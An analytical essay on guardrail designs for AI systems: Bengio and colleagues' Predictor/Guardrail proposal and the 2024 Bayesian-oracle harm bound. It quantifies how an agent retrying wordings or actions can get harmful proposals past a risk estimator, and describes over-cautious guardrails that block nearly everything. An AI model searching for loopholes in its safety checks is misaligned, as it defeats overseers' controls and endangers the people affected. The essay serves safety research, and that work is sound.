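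An appendix makes a similar argument with geometry. Suppose 100 of 10,000 queries matter for a particular harm, and a Predictor's errors point in a random direction in a space with one dimension per query. Those 100 queries then account for 1 percent of the total squared error on average. The chance that they account for 5 percent or more is below 10⁻⁸⁹.

C_bad should be small because training never rewards a Predictor for the consequences of its answers. Training therefore has no direct signal favouring dangerous Predictors, although it could still favour them by accident.

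The figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ shouldn't be taken literally, because real errors often have a common cause. A Predictor that wrongly rates isolating people from their friends as harmless might clear thousands of harmful replies because of that one error. Bengio and colleagues call the calculation illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. They also warn that the geometric argument can fail if training barely penalizes the errors that matter for harm. They suggest looking for dangerous Predictors within narrow loss bands. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it.

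### How search can line up scattered errors

A Predictor with scattered, uncoordinated errors can still do coordinated harm if something outside it selects the cases where it errs. In the earlier chatbot example, suppose instead that the Predictor wrongly clears 1 percent of the wordings of each harmful reply, independently. An agent that wants a harmful reply cleared can try different wordings until one passes.

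| Wordings tried per reply | Chance that all 10,000 replies pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ |
| 100 | about 10⁻¹⁹⁷⁹ |
| 500 | about 10⁻²⁹ |
| 1,000 | 65% |
| 2,000 | 99.998% |

The Predictor's errors are the same in every row. The search can solve each reply separately, so it does not have to find a combination of 10,000 wordings all at once.

This is consistent with Theorem 5.26. Whether a Predictor counts as dangerous depends on what happens when people deploy it, including any search. If the search is long enough, nearly every imperfect Predictor is dangerous, so R_shell is close to 1 and the theorem gives no useful limit.

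The agent doesn't have to intend harm. Suppose every way of doing a task raises the log-odds of harm by 1, the Guardrail's threshold is 0.5, and the Predictor's errors are normal and independent, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The Guardrail then wrongly clears a single proposal 16 percent of the time. An agent that tries something else after each rejection gets a proposal cleared within ten attempts 82 percent of the time.

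The independence assumption overstates the danger here, just as it overstated the safety before. Different wordings of one reply are similar, and the Predictor's training penalizes inconsistent answers to equivalent questions, so if the Predictor detects the danger in one wording, it will probably detect it in most others. The table also shows that moderate search does little harm when the plan needs thousands of separate mistakes. Since the Scaffold is ordinary code, it can count rejections and stop an agent after, say, five attempts. This limit would work less well against an agent that had already learned which proposals pass, because that agent would need few attempts.

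Bengio and colleagues exclude much of this from their safety argument, which doesn't cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or the safety of agentic Scaffolds built around the Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) gives the same limits and adds that agentic extensions are the subject of its current research. Both exclusions are reasonable for a paper about hidden goals in the Predictor. But an agentic Scaffold that searches for actions with low predicted harm will find actions whose harm the Predictor has mistakenly underestimated, so a safety case for such a system would have to address both exclusions together.

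As future work, Bengio and colleagues propose estimating the Predictor's error in judging risk and making the Guardrail's threshold stricter where that error is likely to be large. For example, if the Predictor were estimated to be typically wrong by a factor of three on some kind of question, the Scaffold could require a predicted harm below 0.33 percent instead of 1 percent. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) describes a similar margin, proportional to the uncertainty of an estimated cost, that reduces budget violations. Candidate J, with a predicted harm of 0.05 percent, would still pass unless the estimated error for J were unusually large.

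### Searching for a theory that predicts harm

An earlier proposal, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), searches for high predicted harm instead. It considers a set of theories that fit the data equally well, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. The highest estimate of harm from any of these theories can't be lower than the true probability, because the correct theory is in the set. A majority vote could miss a danger that only the correct theory predicts.

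Real theories aren't all equally plausible, so the proposal ranks them by posterior probability and drops the least plausible. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and every theory ranked above it. The harm estimate is the highest that any remaining theory gives. Suppose there are five theories about a proposed action:

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted chance of harm |
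|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 25% | 1% |
| 3 | 10% | 5% |
| 4 | 4% | 40% |
| 5 | 1% | 90% |

Averaging the theories' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities, gives a 3.3 percent chance of harm. With α = 0.05, the rule keeps the first three theories and gives 5 percent. With α = 0.004, it keeps all five and gives 90 percent.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

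true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm under any remaining theory

at all times and for every action considered, provided that α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability. If that prior is 0.1 and the designer accepts a 5 percent chance of failure, α must be below 0.005, so in this example the system has to use the estimate of 90 percent.

The proof relies on the true theory generating the data. Misleading observations can lower its posterior, but the chance that the posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. As long as the posterior stays above that level, the true theory remains on the list, and the highest estimate there is at least as high as the true theory's.

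The guarantee requires the true theory to be in a countable set of candidates and to have a prior above zero. It also requires exact posteriors, which a learned Predictor can only approximate. If the prior halves with each bit of a theory's length, a true theory of 1,000 bits has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰¹. The list would then have to include theories with almost no support, and one of them would probably predict harm from nearly anything. A second version of the bound avoids α by using the theory with the highest product of posterior and predicted harm, but it requires independent observations from a fixed distribution and holds only after an unspecified number of them.

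The experiment in the 2024 paper is small enough that the posteriors can be calculated exactly. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions with uncertain rewards, and a reward above a certain level causes an explosion that ends the game. The agent considers 1,024 possible reward rules. Over 10,000 games, a very small α made the guardrail reject almost every action, so explosions and rewards were both rare. An α near 1 led to frequent explosions. Intermediate values performed much like ordinary averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that searching for an alarming theory is better than averaging when the guardrail is loose enough to be useful.

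Even a guardrail given the true reward rule let explosions happen frequently when it allowed a 10 percent risk per action. Taking that risk on every action in a game of the maximum length, 25 actions, gives a 93 percent chance of at least one explosion.

The search for harm does have an advantage if the records of harm could be falsified. One theory may predict when harm happens and another when the records show harm. As long as the records are accurate, both theories fit the data equally well, so both would probably remain on the list if α is small enough. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering, whereas an average might give that theory too little weight.

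### Which errors grow

Both kinds of search tend to select items whose harm estimates are wrong in the direction of the search. Searching for outputs with low predicted harm collects underestimates, which are missed dangers, while searching for theories with high predicted harm collects overestimates, which are false alarms. *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (2026) describes the same asymmetry for learned constraints. An optimizer can choose something that violates the real constraint if the learned one is too lenient, but it only loses some acceptable options if the learned one is too strict.

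Searching longer for harm can only raise the estimate, so extra computation can only make the guardrail more cautious. But if one theory in 1,000 looks plausible and wrongly predicts harm from a safe action, a search of 10,000 theories will almost always find at least one, and the guardrail will block nearly everything.

A false alarm is easier to correct than a missed danger, because people can see that the system withheld something and review the decision. But reviewers who see hundreds of false alarms may start approving everything, and operators may switch off a guardrail that makes their system useless. Withholding can also be harmful, such as when a doctor needs an answer during an emergency. The Guardrail's rule relies on withholding being the safe option, and Bengio and colleagues say that cases where it isn't need separate analysis.

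The 2024 paper lists excessive caution as an open problem and suggests a mentor who shows the agent harmless ways to act. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) develops a related idea, in which an agent hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes optimization risky. In theory, the agent's average performance eventually matches or exceeds that of the best mentor, and its own optimizing never causes a simple type of event unless a mentor has already caused one. The design does not yet have a version that real computers can run.

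In a practical system, an agent might search for an action that passes a safety check, while the check searches for the plausible theory that predicts the most harm from each proposed action. The second search would sometimes miss the theory that predicts the danger. If it finds that theory 99 percent of the time, and its failures are independent, an agent that tries 500 dangerous actions has a 99.3 percent chance of getting at least one approved. Bengio and colleagues listed this as an open problem in 2024, asking how to ensure that the agent proposing the actions hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.
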